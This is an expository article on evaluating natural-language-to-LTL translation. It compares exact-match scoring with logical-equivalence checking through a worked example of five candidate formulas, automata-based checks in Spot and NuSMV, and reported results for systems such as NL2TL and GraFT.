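# Exact match and logical equivalence as scores for translated temporal-logic formulas

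## Temporal-logic formulas and what makes a translation right

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of states, such as "the door eventually opens" or "the robot never enters the kitchen". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Engineers now also use it to verify hardware, synthesise controllers and give tasks to robots. A model checker can test a design against an LTL formula, and a planner can compute a route that satisfies one, but someone has to write the formula first, and people often get it wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students on a logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL to translate English sentences into formulas. The students got 47% of their answers wrong in each of two rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong.

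Many systems therefore translate the sentence automatically, in recent years mostly with language models. To evaluate such a system, researchers run it on a dataset that pairs each sentence with a reference formula, the translation recorded as correct. They then compare the system's output for each sentence with the reference formula.

The reference formula is an imperfect substitute for the meaning of the sentence, which no program can inspect directly. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step, or at some strictly later step. The paper distinguishes a translation's syntactic correctness from its semantic correctness (whether it preserves the intended meaning) and from its handling of ambiguity. It holds that nobody can fully evaluate semantic correctness in practice,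 because informal requirements have no authoritative formal version. Comparing the output with a reference formula shows only whether it agrees with the one reading that the dataset records.

### Traces and operators

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the robot is at A" that are true or false at each discrete time step. A trace lists the propositions that hold at each step, written as a sequence of sets. For example, {B}, {A}, ∅, ∅, … describes a robot that is at B, then at A, then at neither place forever. Two propositions give four possible sets at each step (∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B}). Traces in standard LTL are infinite because a statement about what always holds concerns the whole future.

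An infinite trace still fits on one line if it ends in a repeating pattern. Spot's *autwords*, a command in a widely used software library for temporal logic, prints such traces as a finite stem followed by a cycle that repeats for ever, in the form STEM;cycle{CYCLE}. With ! for "not" and & for "and", the robot's trace becomes

!A & B; A & !B; cycle{!A & !B}

and a trace on which A always holds while B holds at every other step becomes cycle{A & B; A & !B}. The negations are needed. If a step does not mention a proposition, Spot leaves its value open, so that "B; A; cycle{!A & !B}" covers four different traces. Where a trace appears below as a short list such as "B, A", only the named proposition holds at each listed step, and nothing holds afterwards.

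The documentation of Spot explains the temporal operators in plain words, and the readings in this table follow it.

| Formula | Reading | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F A (eventually) | A holds now or at some later step | ∅, {A}, then ∅ for ever | ∅ for ever |
| G A (always) | A holds now and at every later step | {A} for ever | {A}, {A}, then ∅ for ever |
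| X A (next) | A holds at the next step | ∅, {A}, then ∅ for ever | {A}, then ∅ for ever |
| A U B (until) | B holds now or later, and A holds at every step before that | {A}, {A}, {B}, then ∅ for ever | {A} for ever |
| A W B (weak until) | Like A U B, but B may never hold, provided that A then holds for ever | {A} for ever | {A}, ∅, {B}, then ∅ for ever |

Most of the examples below depend on the exact definition of until. With steps numbered from 0, a trace satisfies A U B if B holds at some step i and A holds at every step j < i. If B holds at step 0, there are no earlier steps to check, so the formula is true whether or not A ever holds. A need not hold at step i itself. A and B can also be whole formulas, which hold at a step if the rest of the trace, starting from that step, satisfies them. Operators can therefore nest. For example, G F A is true of a trace if A holds at infinitely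 many steps.

Weak until drops the requirement that B eventually become true. York University's lecture slides *Linear Temporal Logic* define A W B as (A U B) ∨ G A, where ∨ is "or".

People misunderstand both details. When Greenman and colleagues had students explain formulas in English, half of the 57 students in one round and 9 of the 11 in another treated U as W. A smaller group believed that A must become false at the moment B becomes true.

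### Lifted formulas

Most sentences that people want to translate mention particular things, such as a shop or a sensor. A translator has to work out which proposition each phrase refers to and how the propositions fit together in time, and many systems separate these tasks. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe one such system, Lang2LTL, in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*. In their worked example, a command mentions "the store on Main Street" and "the bank". The system picks out these phrases, matches them to the database entries walmart and chase, and replaces them with the placeholders A and B. The command becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B." A language model translates this into F A ∧ (¬A U B), where ∧ is "and" and ¬ is "not", and the system then puts walmart and chase back in place of the letters.

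The version with placeholders is a lifted formula. Lifting keeps the output vocabulary small (Lang2LTL needs at most ten operators and five propositions) and lets researchers pool training data from unrelated domains. F A and F B are different lifted formulas, but they have the same skeleton, which is the lifted formula without regard to which letter stands where.

A score on lifted formulas leaves out mistakes in matching phrases to the things they refer to, and these can be considerable. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested language models on sentences about placeholders such as prop_1 and prop_2, to measure how well the models handle logical structure apart from any domain. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on about 68% of these sentences, but on only 48% of the requirements for a robot that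 moves among coloured regions. The robot set included only formulas that suited the robot's map, so the gap between the two results does not isolate the effect of matching.

Other researchers prefer not to lift at all. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) supply each requirement with a description of every proposition, such as "lane departure detected" for p. They argue that a sentence about a sensor that must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle could become G(q → F s) or G(p → F r), depending on what the letters denote. A translator that sees only the sentence cannot choose between them.

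### Validity, entailment and equivalence

An output is syntactically valid if an LTL parser can read it, and only a valid output has a meaning to evaluate. For example, "F A ∧ (¬A U" is invalid because the until operator, U, has no right-hand side. Validity depends on the parser's conventions. According to Spot's *Common input and output options for LTL/PSL formulas*, the string GFa is the formula G(F(a)), whereas gfa is the name of a single proposition. Liu and colleagues train their models on prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments and needs no parentheses. In this notation, the formula from their worked example is & F A U ! A B.

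Validity is weak evidence that a formula is correct. Andresel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 70 requirements without their own aids. It produced valid formulas in 95.7% of cases, but formulas with the expected meaning in only 68.5%.

A somewhat stricter check tests whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning at least one trace satisfies it, and non-trivial, meaning at least one trace violates it. Quansah and Bonnah filter their system's outputs this way, reasoning that a requirement satisfied by no trace or every trace usually signals a failed translation. The filter passes 86% of the outputs, but only 28% of all outputs have the same meaning as the reference formula. The filter can also reject a faithful translation. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave their robot commands such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter", for which the right formula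 is a contradiction and the right behaviour is to abort.

Two relations between formulas matter for scoring, entailment and logical equivalence. One formula entails another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The first is then at least as strong as the second, and strictly stronger if the second does not entail the first. Two formulas are logically equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them, which means that each entails the other. Quansah and Bonnah test equivalence by checking, in each direction, that no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other. Software can decide both entailment and equivalence by turning the formulas into Büchi automata, finite-state machines that accept or reject infinite traces.

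One trace is enough to show that two formulas are not equivalent, if it satisfies one and violates the other. Such a trace is a distinguishing trace for the pair. Showing that two formulas are equivalent takes an argument about all traces, though often a short one. For example, the York slides define the weak until operator, A W B, as (A U B) ∨ G A, while Liu and colleagues define it as A U (B ∨ G A). The strings differ, but the formulas are equivalent. If A holds at every step up to some point and then forever from that point on, A always holds, so the second definition allows nothing that the first does not. Conversely, if A always holds, G A is true at the first step, so the second definition is also satisfied.

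### One instruction and five outputs

The running example is Lang2LTL's instruction "Go to A, but only after visiting B", whose reference formula is F A ∧ (¬A U B). Suppose five translators return the following formulas.

| Output | Formula | Relation to the reference formula | Distinguishing trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬A U B) ∧ F A | Equivalent | None exists |
| 2 | F A ∧ (¬A W B) | Equivalent | None exists |
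| 3 | F(B ∧ F A) | Strictly weaker | A, B, A |
| 4 | F A ∧ (¬B U A) | Neither weaker nor stronger | B, A |
| 5 | F A ∧ (¬A U (B ∧ ¬A)) | Strictly stronger | A and B together at the first step |

The reference formula can be restated in terms of first visits. Let a be the first step at which A holds and b the first step at which B holds, with either infinite if the visit never happens. The part ¬A U B is true if B holds at some step and A holds at no earlier step. If any step meets this condition, the first B step does too, so ¬A U B is true exactly when b is finite and b ≤ a. The other part, F A, requires a to be finite. A trace therefore satisfies the reference formula exactly when a is finite and b ≤ a. Both parts are needed. For example, a robot that visits B and then stops forever satisfies ¬A U B without ever reaching A.

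Output 1 has the same two parts in the opposite order. A conjunction is true when both parts are true, regardless of their order, so the same traces satisfy both formulas.

Output 2 uses weak until instead of until. On its own, ¬A W B is weaker than ¬A U B, because a robot that never goes anywhere satisfies it. Liu and colleagues use this weaker pattern for commands of pure avoidance, such as avoiding a school until seeing a bookstore, where the robot may never see one. The difference disappears when the formula also requires F A. ¬A W B means (¬A U B) ∨ G ¬A, and F A rules out G ¬A, the case in which A never happens, which leaves F A ∧ (¬A U B). Confusing the two operators is therefore not an error here, although it would be in a formula without F A.

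Output 3 is true of a trace if B holds at some step and A holds at that step or later. Every trace that satisfies the reference formula meets this condition, because the robot is at B at step b and first visits A at step a, where b ≤ a and a is finite. The reference formula therefore entails output 3. The converse fails on the trace A, B, A. The last two steps satisfy output 3, but the robot visits A before its first visit to B, which the instruction forbids. In the catalogue of task types that Liu and colleagues use, output 3 is the formula for "Sequence Visit" and the reference formula is the one for "Ordered Visit". Commands of the two types can be worded similarly. One of their sequence commands asks for a sandwich shop "followed by" a café, and one of their ordered commands asks for a gift shop "but not until" the robot has found a currency exchange.

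Output 4 exchanges the letters inside the until. It requires the robot to reach A and not to be at B before then. In terms of first visits, a is finite and a ≤ b. The trace B, A satisfies the reference formula and violates output 4. A trace on which the robot visits A at the first step and nothing afterwards satisfies output 4 and violates the reference formula. Neither formula therefore entails the other, though they overlap on the traces where a and b are the same finite step. F A is redundant in this output, since ¬B U A already requires that A happen. Greenman and colleagues found similar redundancy in some of their students' correct answers, where adding F y to x U y does not change the meaning but suggests that the writer mistook U for W.

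Output 5 requires a step at which B holds and A does not, with no A before it. The first visit to A must then come strictly after the first visit to B (b < a, where a is finite). Since b < a implies b ≤ a, output 5 entails the reference formula. The two formulas differ only on traces where the first visits to A and B coincide. If A and B both hold at the first step, the trace satisfies the reference formula, because until does not require its left side to hold at the step where its right side first holds. Output 5 requires A to be false at that step, so the trace violates it. Such a trace could occur if A were a railway station and B a café inside it. The English leaves unclear whether someone who is in both at once has gone to the station "only after visiting" the café, but the reference formula counts this as correct.

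### Four kinds of score

Exact match counts an output as correct only if its string or token sequence is identical to the reference formula, so it rejects all five outputs. A logical-equivalence check accepts outputs 1 and 2 and rejects the other three. A test on example traces evaluates the output and the reference formula on a chosen set of traces and compares the verdicts, so its result depends on which traces are chosen. If the only trace were B, A, the test would reject output 4 and accept the rest. Partial-credit scores measure how closely an output resembles the reference formula, in its symbols or in the traces that satisfy it, and can give outputs 3, 4 and 5 a score between zero and full marks.

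## The case for exact match

Exact match wrongly rejects outputs 1 and 2 of the running example, but it never accepts a formula with the wrong meaning, as long as the same parser reads both strings. If the output and the reference formula are the same string, the same traces satisfy them. An exact-match score is therefore a lower bound on the share of outputs that are logically equivalent to their reference formulas. This bound is most informative when the score is high. If a translator scores 97%, exact match can have wrongly rejected at most 3% of its outputs. If it scores 40%, anywhere from 40% to 100% of its outputs could be equivalent to their references.

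Exact match also takes only one pass over two short strings, with no solver or time limit. Anyone who has the outputs will get the same result.

This matters more for logics richer than LTL. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, work with ATL\*, a logic about what groups of agents can achieve no matter what the other agents do. For example, the formula ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F at_base means that the drone has a strategy that guarantees its return to base. They consider that equivalence in ATL\* takes a lot of computation to check, so they look for an exact match first and then use a language model as a judge. For some logics, no general equivalence checker can exist, though a program can still compare formulas as strings. First-order logic, which can express statements about "every robot" or "some door", is undecidable, and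 so is any temporal logic that contains it.

Exact match also agrees with the way that fine-tuned translators learn. These models write a formula one token at a time. If the reference formula has tokens x₁, …, x_T, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

ℓ = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | sentence, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so e^(−ℓ) is the probability that the model writes exactly the reference string when it samples each token in turn. Lowering the loss on an example therefore raises the chance of an exact match on it. The loss gives no credit for equivalent formulas. In prefix notation, the reference formula of the running example begins with & F and output 1 begins with & U. Both beginnings can lead to a correct translation, but training rewards only the first. This makes exact match a good test of whether training has achieved its objective, but it is a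 weaker argument for using exact match to measure translation quality, because the order of the conjuncts makes no difference to a robot's planner.

### From raw strings to normalised formulas

The strictest version of exact match compares the raw strings character by character. It rejects an output that has an extra space, uses && for &, or adds harmless parentheses, as in (F A) & ((!A) U B). Aruta and colleagues avoid some of these rejections by standardising spaces, letter case and operator symbols before comparing. Ignoring case would be risky in Spot's notation, where F is an operator and f can name a proposition.

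A second version compares token sequences in prefix notation, which has no parentheses, so optional parentheses can't affect the score. A third parses both formulas and compares their syntax trees. In the definition that Bayat and colleagues use, operators are the tree's internal nodes and propositions are its leaves. The prefix form of the reference formula, & F A U ! A B, lists the tree's seven nodes from the top down and from left to right. As long as each operator takes a fixed number of arguments, this list determines the tree, so comparing prefix tokens gives the same result as comparing trees.

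A more lenient version rewrites both formulas into a standard form before comparing them. The simplest rewriting sorts the arguments of "and" and "or" alphabetically. In output 1, this puts the conjunct F A before U ! A B, which gives the reference formula. Output 2 still doesn't match, because sorting leaves its weak until operator, W, in place.

Output 2 needs two further steps. The first replaces derived operators with their definitions. Brunello, Montanari and Reynolds (2019), in *Synthesis of LTL Formulas from Natural Language Texts*, build LTL from ¬, ∨, X and U alone, and define F A as true U A and G A as ¬F ¬A. With A W B defined as (A U B) ∨ G A, output 2 becomes

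F A ∧ ((¬A U B) ∨ G ¬A).

G ¬A is defined as ¬F ¬¬A, which simplifies to ¬F A. Output 2 then has the form p ∧ (q ∨ ¬p), where p is F A and q is ¬A U B. This reduces by propositional logic to p ∧ q, which is the reference formula.

Whether the match succeeds depends on which definition of W the program uses. Liu and colleagues' definition, A U (B ∨ G A), turns output 2 into F A ∧ (¬A U (B ∨ G ¬A)). This is equally correct, but the match fails because G ¬A is now inside the until, where the propositional rule cannot be applied to it.

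| Formula | Prefix tokens | Same tokens or tree as the reference | Match after sorting | Match after sorting, expanding W as (A U B) ∨ G A, and simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | & F A U ! A B | | | |
| Output 1 | & U ! A B F A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output 2 | & F A W ! A B | No | No | Yes |
| Output 3 | F & B F A | No | No | No |
| Output 4 | & F A U ! B A | No | No | No |
| Output 5 | & F A U ! A & B ! A | No | No | No |

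Outputs 3, 4 and 5 fail in every column, as they should. Each rewriting step produces an equivalent formula, so rewriting can never make two formulas with different meanings match.

### Equivalent formulas that do not match

The false negatives of exact match, meaning correct outputs that it rejects, fall mostly into four classes.

| Class | Example of an equivalent pair | Step that makes the pair match |
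|---|---|---|
| Reordering | F A ∧ F B; F B ∧ F A | Sort the arguments of ∧ and ∨ |
| Duality | G ¬A; ¬F A | Move negations inwards until they apply only to propositions |
| Derived operators | A → B; ¬A ∨ B | Replace derived operators with their definitions |
| Redundancy | F A ∧ (¬A U B); F A ∧ F B ∧ (¬A U B) | Apply a simplification rule written for the case |

The number of equivalent trees grows quickly with the number of conjuncts. Three conjuncts have six orders, and a binary tree can group each order in two ways, which gives twelve trees. A program that sorts conjuncts must therefore first flatten nested "and"s into a single list.

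Redundancy is the hardest class to remove. The example in the table is a natural translation of "Go to A, but only after visiting B", since the instruction implies a visit to B. But F B is redundant, like F A in output 4. Sorting and propositional rules cannot detect the redundancy. The program needs a rule specific to until, that x U y entails F y. Output 2 also belongs in this class, because expanding the derived operator W is not enough to produce a match.

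Some equivalent pairs fall outside the four classes. For example, matching G(A ∧ B) with G A ∧ G B requires another rule. Adding rules reduces the false negatives, but it also reduces the advantage of simplicity. A normaliser that gave two formulas the same string exactly when they were equivalent would itself be an equivalence checker, with the same drawbacks.

### Matching strings with different meanings

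An exact match guarantees the same meaning only if everyone reads the string in the same way. One source of trouble is operator precedence, the convention that determines which operator applies first when parentheses are missing. Suppose that a dataset and a translator both write

F A & !A U B.

Without parentheses, the formula F A ∧ ¬A U B has two readings. If U binds more tightly than ∧, it means F A ∧ (¬A U B), which is the reference formula. If ∧ binds more tightly, it means (F A ∧ ¬A) U B, which is strictly weaker. A robot that is at B in the first step and never goes to A satisfies the second reading but violates the first. An output that matches the reference string scores 100% under either convention, but a planner that uses the other convention will carry out a different task. An equivalence checker would not detect the problem, because it would parse the output and the reference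 in the same way. Either prefix notation or full parentheses would prevent the ambiguity.

The choice between finite and infinite traces can also change what a string means. On a finite trace, for instance, G F A requires only that A hold at the last step.

### NL2TL

Chen, Gandhi and colleagues report the best-known results of this kind in *NL2TL* (2023). They fine-tuned T5, a language model that turns one text into another, on about 28,000 pairs of lifted sentences and formulas. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can put time limits on its operators. About 15,000 of the pairs were new. For these, a program generated random formulas, GPT-3 translated them into English, and human annotators corrected the sentences.

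The paper reports "binary accuracy", described as "100% right or not", on the grounds that a small difference between formulas can greatly change their meaning. It does not explain how to decide whether an output is right. The accompanying training and test scripts count an output as correct only if its text is identical to the reference text, so the published figures are very probably exact-match scores. The larger T5 model reached 97.52% on the GPT-3-assisted sentences and 90.12% on instructions that volunteers wrote.

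By the lower-bound argument, at most 2.5% of the outputs on the first test set can be false negatives. This is probably because the sentences follow the formulas closely, rather than because there are few formulas, since the new dataset contains 14,438 different ones. In one pair, for example, the sentence names its three propositions in the same order as the formula and has the word "implies" where the formula has the operator "imply". The random generator also uses each proposition only once per formula, which leaves little room for redundancy like that in output 2. Volunteers' instructions may leave more freedom in how the formula is written, so such differences could account for part of the lower score on the second test set.

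When Chen and colleagues trained the same model to write operators as words in prefix order, its accuracy on the GPT-3-assisted sentences was 73.10%, compared with 97.52% in the usual infix order. They attribute the difference to infix being closer to ordinary sentences. Redundant parentheses cannot explain it, because they can spoil a match only in infix notation, which scored higher. Exact-match scores are therefore hard to compare between systems that write the same formulas in different notations.

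In a later comparison, Quansah and Bonnah ran NL2TL on their own requirements, which come with descriptions of the propositions. Only 6.8% of its outputs were equivalent to the reference formula. An equivalence check accepts different ways of writing the same formula, so such differences cannot explain the low score. This test used different sentences and a different task from NL2TL's own, and 41.3% of the outputs were not valid formulas.

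Chen and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that comparing tokens and comparing truth values both have drawbacks, and that the field needs a more effective measure.

### Grammar-Forced Translation

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tunes T5 on lifted sentences, but lets it choose only tokens that the logic's grammar permits at each point. This leaves between 1 and 20 candidates instead of about 32,000. The same restriction applies during training, where the cross-entropy calculation leaves out the forbidden tokens. The model therefore doesn't have to learn to avoid ungrammatical formulas, but it still has to learn the spelling used in the dataset, because the grammar allows both F and U after &.

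The GraFT paper reports tests of the system on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of robot commands. The table also shows the paper's results for NL2TL when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, identifies the propositions.

| System | Training examples | CW | GLTL | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 500 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| GraFT | 500 | 97.7% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| NL2TL | 2,000 | 98.2% | 97.4% | 86.7% |
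| GraFT | 2,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

It is unclear whether these figures are exact-match scores. The paper defines accuracy for the lifting step, where each test either succeeds or fails, but gives no criterion for a correct translation. If GraFT's results with 2,000 examples are exact-match scores, an equivalence check could raise them by at most 0.9 percentage points, so the distinction matters little for those results.

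It matters much more for the experiments in which English and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested on all three. On the dataset left out of training, GraFT scored 63.2% for CW, 41.1% for GLTL and 21.2% for Navigation. If these are exact-match scores, some of the rejected outputs may be correct formulas written differently from the reference. Unfamiliar data cannot fully explain the low scores, because in the same experiments GraFT scored only between 48.3% and 73.1% on the datasets it was trained on.

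The name of a score can also be misleading. *GinSign* (2025) reports "logical equivalence" of 95–100% for NL2TL and Lang2LTL, but describes the measure as checking whether the temporal operators and lifted propositions are syntactically correct.

### When exact match loses little

Exact match should reject the fewest correct translations when the training and test formulas come from the same library of templates. The datasets in GraFT's evaluation come close to this. CW has 2,130 sentences but only 39 different formulas, Navigation has 7,079 sentences and 142 formulas, and GLTL has 11,153 sentences and 188 formulas. On average, each formula appears with 50 to 60 sentences and is always written the same way. A model fine-tuned on such data is unlikely to write the formula differently.

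The available results are consistent with this but do not prove it. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), English, Walker and colleagues remark that reported string-exact accuracies often exceed 90%. They tested NL2TL's T5 model with a semantic check instead, and it scored between 94.9% and 100% on seven datasets, three of which they had built from a library of 43 templates. Measuring what exact match loses would require both scores for the same outputs.

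Exact match may underrate a prompted language model more than one trained on the dataset, because the prompted model has seen far fewer examples of how the dataset's formulas are spelled. Chen and colleagues report 38% to 59% for GPT-3 on three domains, against 95% to 97% for their own system. If they scored both by string comparison, spelling may explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. English, Walker and colleagues used a semantic check, and the best prompted system, based on GPT-4.1-mini, still scored only 78.3% to 92.9%.

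Rule-based translators can have the same difficulty. *Merging Two Grammar Worlds* (2025) describes a parser that derives signal temporal logic from the grammatical structure of a sentence. About 54% of its outputs match the reference formula exactly, but their similarity to the reference is about 97%. Some of the near misses may be equivalent formulas and others small but serious errors like output 4, and we can't tell which are which from either score.

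## The case for checking logical equivalence

A logical-equivalence check can show whether an output that looks different from the reference formula also means something different, which a string comparison cannot. The argument for this check rests on how people use formulas. A model checker uses a formula to determine whether a design allows any forbidden trace, and a planner uses one to determine which routes count as solutions. Both results depend only on which traces satisfy the formula, so two formulas satisfied by exactly the same traces are the same specification. On this view, outputs 1 and 2 of the running example are as good as the reference formula. Quansah and Bonnah take this position and use the share of equivalent outputs as their main measure.

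Equivalent formulas are not fully interchangeable, because they can give tools different amounts of work. Duret-Lutz (2014), in *LTL Translation Improvements in Spot 1.0*, gives the example of F F a, which produces an automaton with three states, while F a produces one with two. Some equivalent formulas are also harder for people to read. Duret-Lutz (2026), in *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, generates random formulas and keeps those equivalent to a U b. One of them is (a ↔ F b) U b, where ↔ means "if and only if". F b is true at every step before the b that ends the until, so a ↔ F b means the same as a at those steps. An equivalence check gives this formula a full score, though few engineers would want to maintain it.

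### How the check works

No program can test infinitely many traces one by one, so the check searches for a distinguishing trace instead. For two formulas φ and ψ, such a trace satisfies either φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. The check therefore has four steps:

1. Form φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton.
3. Test whether each automaton is empty, meaning that it accepts no trace at all.
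4. If both are empty, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, any trace that either automaton accepts is a distinguishing trace.

A Büchi automaton has a finite number of states, one of them initial and some of them accepting. It reads a trace one step at a time, and each transition has a condition such as "A but not B". The automaton accepts a trace if some run over it visits accepting states infinitely often. Acceptance can't depend on where the run ends, because an infinite trace has no last step.

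In the translation that Duret-Lutz describes in the 2014 paper, each state stands for a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The program splits this formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on. For until, it uses the equation

φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)).

The formula φ U ψ holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. This rule alone would allow a run in which φ always holds and ψ never does. Spot therefore attaches a promise that ψ will eventually hold to the second option, and rejects any run in which that promise continues for ever.

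The reference formula is F A ∧ (¬A U B), and output 3 is F(B ∧ F A). An automaton for the traces that satisfy output 3 but violate the reference needs four states.

| State | What has happened so far | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | Neither A nor B | Neither: stay. A without B: go to 1. B: none, so the run ends |
| 1 | A, but not B | No B: stay. B without A: go to 2. Both: go to 3 |
| 2 | A, then B, and no A since | No A: stay. A: go to 3 |
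| 3 (accepting) | A, then B, with A again at that step or later | Anything: stay |

If B occurs in state 0, the robot has reached B no later than A. The trace then satisfies the reference if the robot visits A at some point, and violates output 3 if it never does. This automaton should accept neither kind of trace, so the run ends.

To test for emptiness, a program searches for an accepting state that is reachable from the initial state and lies on a cycle. State 3 qualifies because it loops to itself. The path 0, 1, 2, 3 gives the trace A, B, A, which is the distinguishing trace from the original comparison of the five outputs. The path 0, 1, 3 gives a shorter trace, in which the robot is at A alone and then at A and B together. A checker may return either. According to the documentation for Spot's *ltlcross*, a tool that tests automata translators, the examples always consist of a finite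 stem and a repeating cycle. Such an example exists whenever the automaton is not empty, because an accepting run through finitely many states must return to some accepting state, and repeating that loop forever gives another accepting run.

The test in the other direction searches for traces that satisfy the reference but violate output 3. The automaton starts in a state where neither A nor B has happened. The run ends if A happens without B, which violates the reference, or together with B, which satisfies output 3. If B happens without A, the automaton moves to a second state, where the reference still requires a visit to A but the negation of output 3 forbids A from then on. A run can stay in this state forever only by never visiting A, so the state is not accepting. The first state is not accepting either, because B is still to come. The automaton therefore accepts no traces, which proves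 that the reference entails output 3. Together, the two tests show that output 3 is strictly weaker than the reference.

### Running it in Spot and NuSMV

Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* describes a variant of this procedure. The library translates φ, ψ and their negations separately, then combines the automata in pairs. The product of each pair accepts exactly the traces that both automata accept, so it replaces the conjunction. Negating a formula before translation adds only one symbol, whereas complementing a Büchi automaton can take a lot of computation. By default, *ltlcross* abandons a complement that would exceed 500 states.

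In Python, one call performs the whole check and returns a yes or no:

```
spot.are_equivalent("(a U b) U a", "b U a")
```

The answer is yes. The same test from the command line is

```
ltlfilt -c -f '(a U b) U a' --equivalent-to 'b U a'
```

This prints 1, the number of input formulas equivalent to b U a. At every step before a first holds, a is false, so a U b can be true only if b holds at that step. Both formulas therefore require b at every step until a holds. Sorting arguments and expanding derived operators would not make the two formulas match, since until is the only operator in either. With F(B & F A) as the input and F A & (!A U B) as the target, the count is 0.

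These commands give a verdict without a trace. The web application that Duret-Lutz presents in the 2026 paper also returns distinguishing traces, and the paper includes a few lines of Python that do the same for one direction. Its example compares G(p → F q), in which every p needs a q at the same step or later, with G p → F q, in which q need only occur if p always holds. The program returns

!p | q; p & !q; cycle{!q}

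On this trace, p holds at the second step and no q follows, so the trace violates the first formula. The first step is enough to satisfy the second formula, because either p is false or q is true there.

A model checker such as NuSMV can answer the same question. NuSMV takes a model of a system and a formula, and decides whether every trace of the model satisfies the formula. To check equivalence, the evaluator declares the propositions as variables and leaves them unconstrained, so that the model allows every trace. The formula states that φ holds if and only if ψ does:

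```
MODULE main
VAR a : boolean; b : boolean;
LTLSPEC (F a & (!a U b)) <-> F (b & F a)
```

The names are in lower case because NuSMV reserves the letter A. Here NuSMV would report that the specification is false and print a counterexample. York University's *02 Model Checking* notes that counterexamples make debugging easier, but that a checker can run out of memory and leave the answer unknown.

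The model can also include facts about the world. If A and B are different rooms, one more line in the model can rule out the robot being in both at once. Output 5 is then equivalent to the reference formula, because the two differ only on traces where the first visits to A and B coincide. Spot's *ltlfilt* has an option that adds such a constraint to a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) likewise defines equivalence relative to an environment, counting only traces that can occur in it. An equivalence score over all traces is therefore the strictest version, and it can reject an output that differs from the reference only on traces no real robot could produce.

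Both tools are far more complicated than a string comparison, so they leave more room for bugs. Researchers look for these bugs by comparing tools with each other. *ltlcross* runs several translators on a formula and its negation, and reports an error if any trace is accepted by both an automaton for the formula and an automaton for its negation. In one example from its documentation, four translators give consistent results, while the fifth's results conflict with theirs and with each other.

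### Cost, timeouts and invalid outputs

Deciding whether two LTL formulas are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. For algorithms that translate the formula into an automaton, this is because the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

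Benchmark formulas are usually short enough to check quickly. In a sample run in Spot's documentation, the library translated three random formulas over two propositions, and their negations, into automata with one to three states, taking about 0.03 seconds for each. Quansah and Bonnah ran Spot's equivalence checker on 15 million formulas to confirm that converting each one into their intermediate language and back preserved its meaning. The check can therefore run at scale, though these were easy cases because the two formulas in each comparison should have been almost identical.

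Some comparisons may still exceed the evaluator's time limit, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose a translator produces N outputs, and the checker proves E of them equivalent and times out on T. The true share of equivalent outputs lies between E/N and (E + T)/N. Reporting E/N counts every timeout as an error. Reporting E/(N − T) excludes timeouts, which biases the test towards short formulas because long ones are more likely to time out. A careful evaluator reports T so that readers can work out both bounds. Comparing strings first can reduce T, because an exact match needs no solver.

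An invalid output, one that no parser can read, has no traces, so the checker cannot compare it with the reference. Quansah and Bonnah keep such outputs in the denominator and count them as errors. Leaving them out would reward a translator for failing to produce a formula on hard sentences, and results from Andresel and colleagues show that this can badly mislead. Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced only 7 valid formulas for their 70 requirements, and 5 of these were equivalent to the reference. With their system, LTLGuard, it produced 55, of which 28 were equivalent. The share of valid outputs that were equivalent fell from 71% to 51%, although the number of correct translations rose more than fivefold.

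### Finite and infinite traces

Whether two formulas are equivalent also depends on whether they are interpreted over finite or infinite traces. Robot tasks and business processes usually end, so many researchers interpret their formulas over finite traces, using a variant of LTL called LTLf. F G a and G F a are equivalent in LTLf. G F a requires only that a hold at the last step of a finite trace. F G a requires a to hold from some step to the end, which is possible exactly when a holds at the last step. The formulas are not equivalent on infinite traces. The trace cycle{a; !a} satisfies G F a, because a keeps recurring, but violates F G a, because a never holds permanently. An equivalence check would therefore accept one formula as a translation of the other under finite-trace semantics but reject it under infinite-trace semantics.

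A common shortcut is to run an infinite-trace checker on finite-trace formulas. Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, prove that this is partly safe. If a formula has no next operator (X), repeating the last step of a finite trace forever does not change whether the trace satisfies it. Two such formulas that disagree on a finite trace therefore also disagree on an infinite one, so the shortcut cannot wrongly accept an output. It can still wrongly reject one, as with F G a and G F a, which are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones. If the formulas contain X, the shortcut can also wrongly accept an output. For example, ¬X a and X ¬a are equivalent on infinite traces but differ at the last step of a finite trace, where there is no next step.

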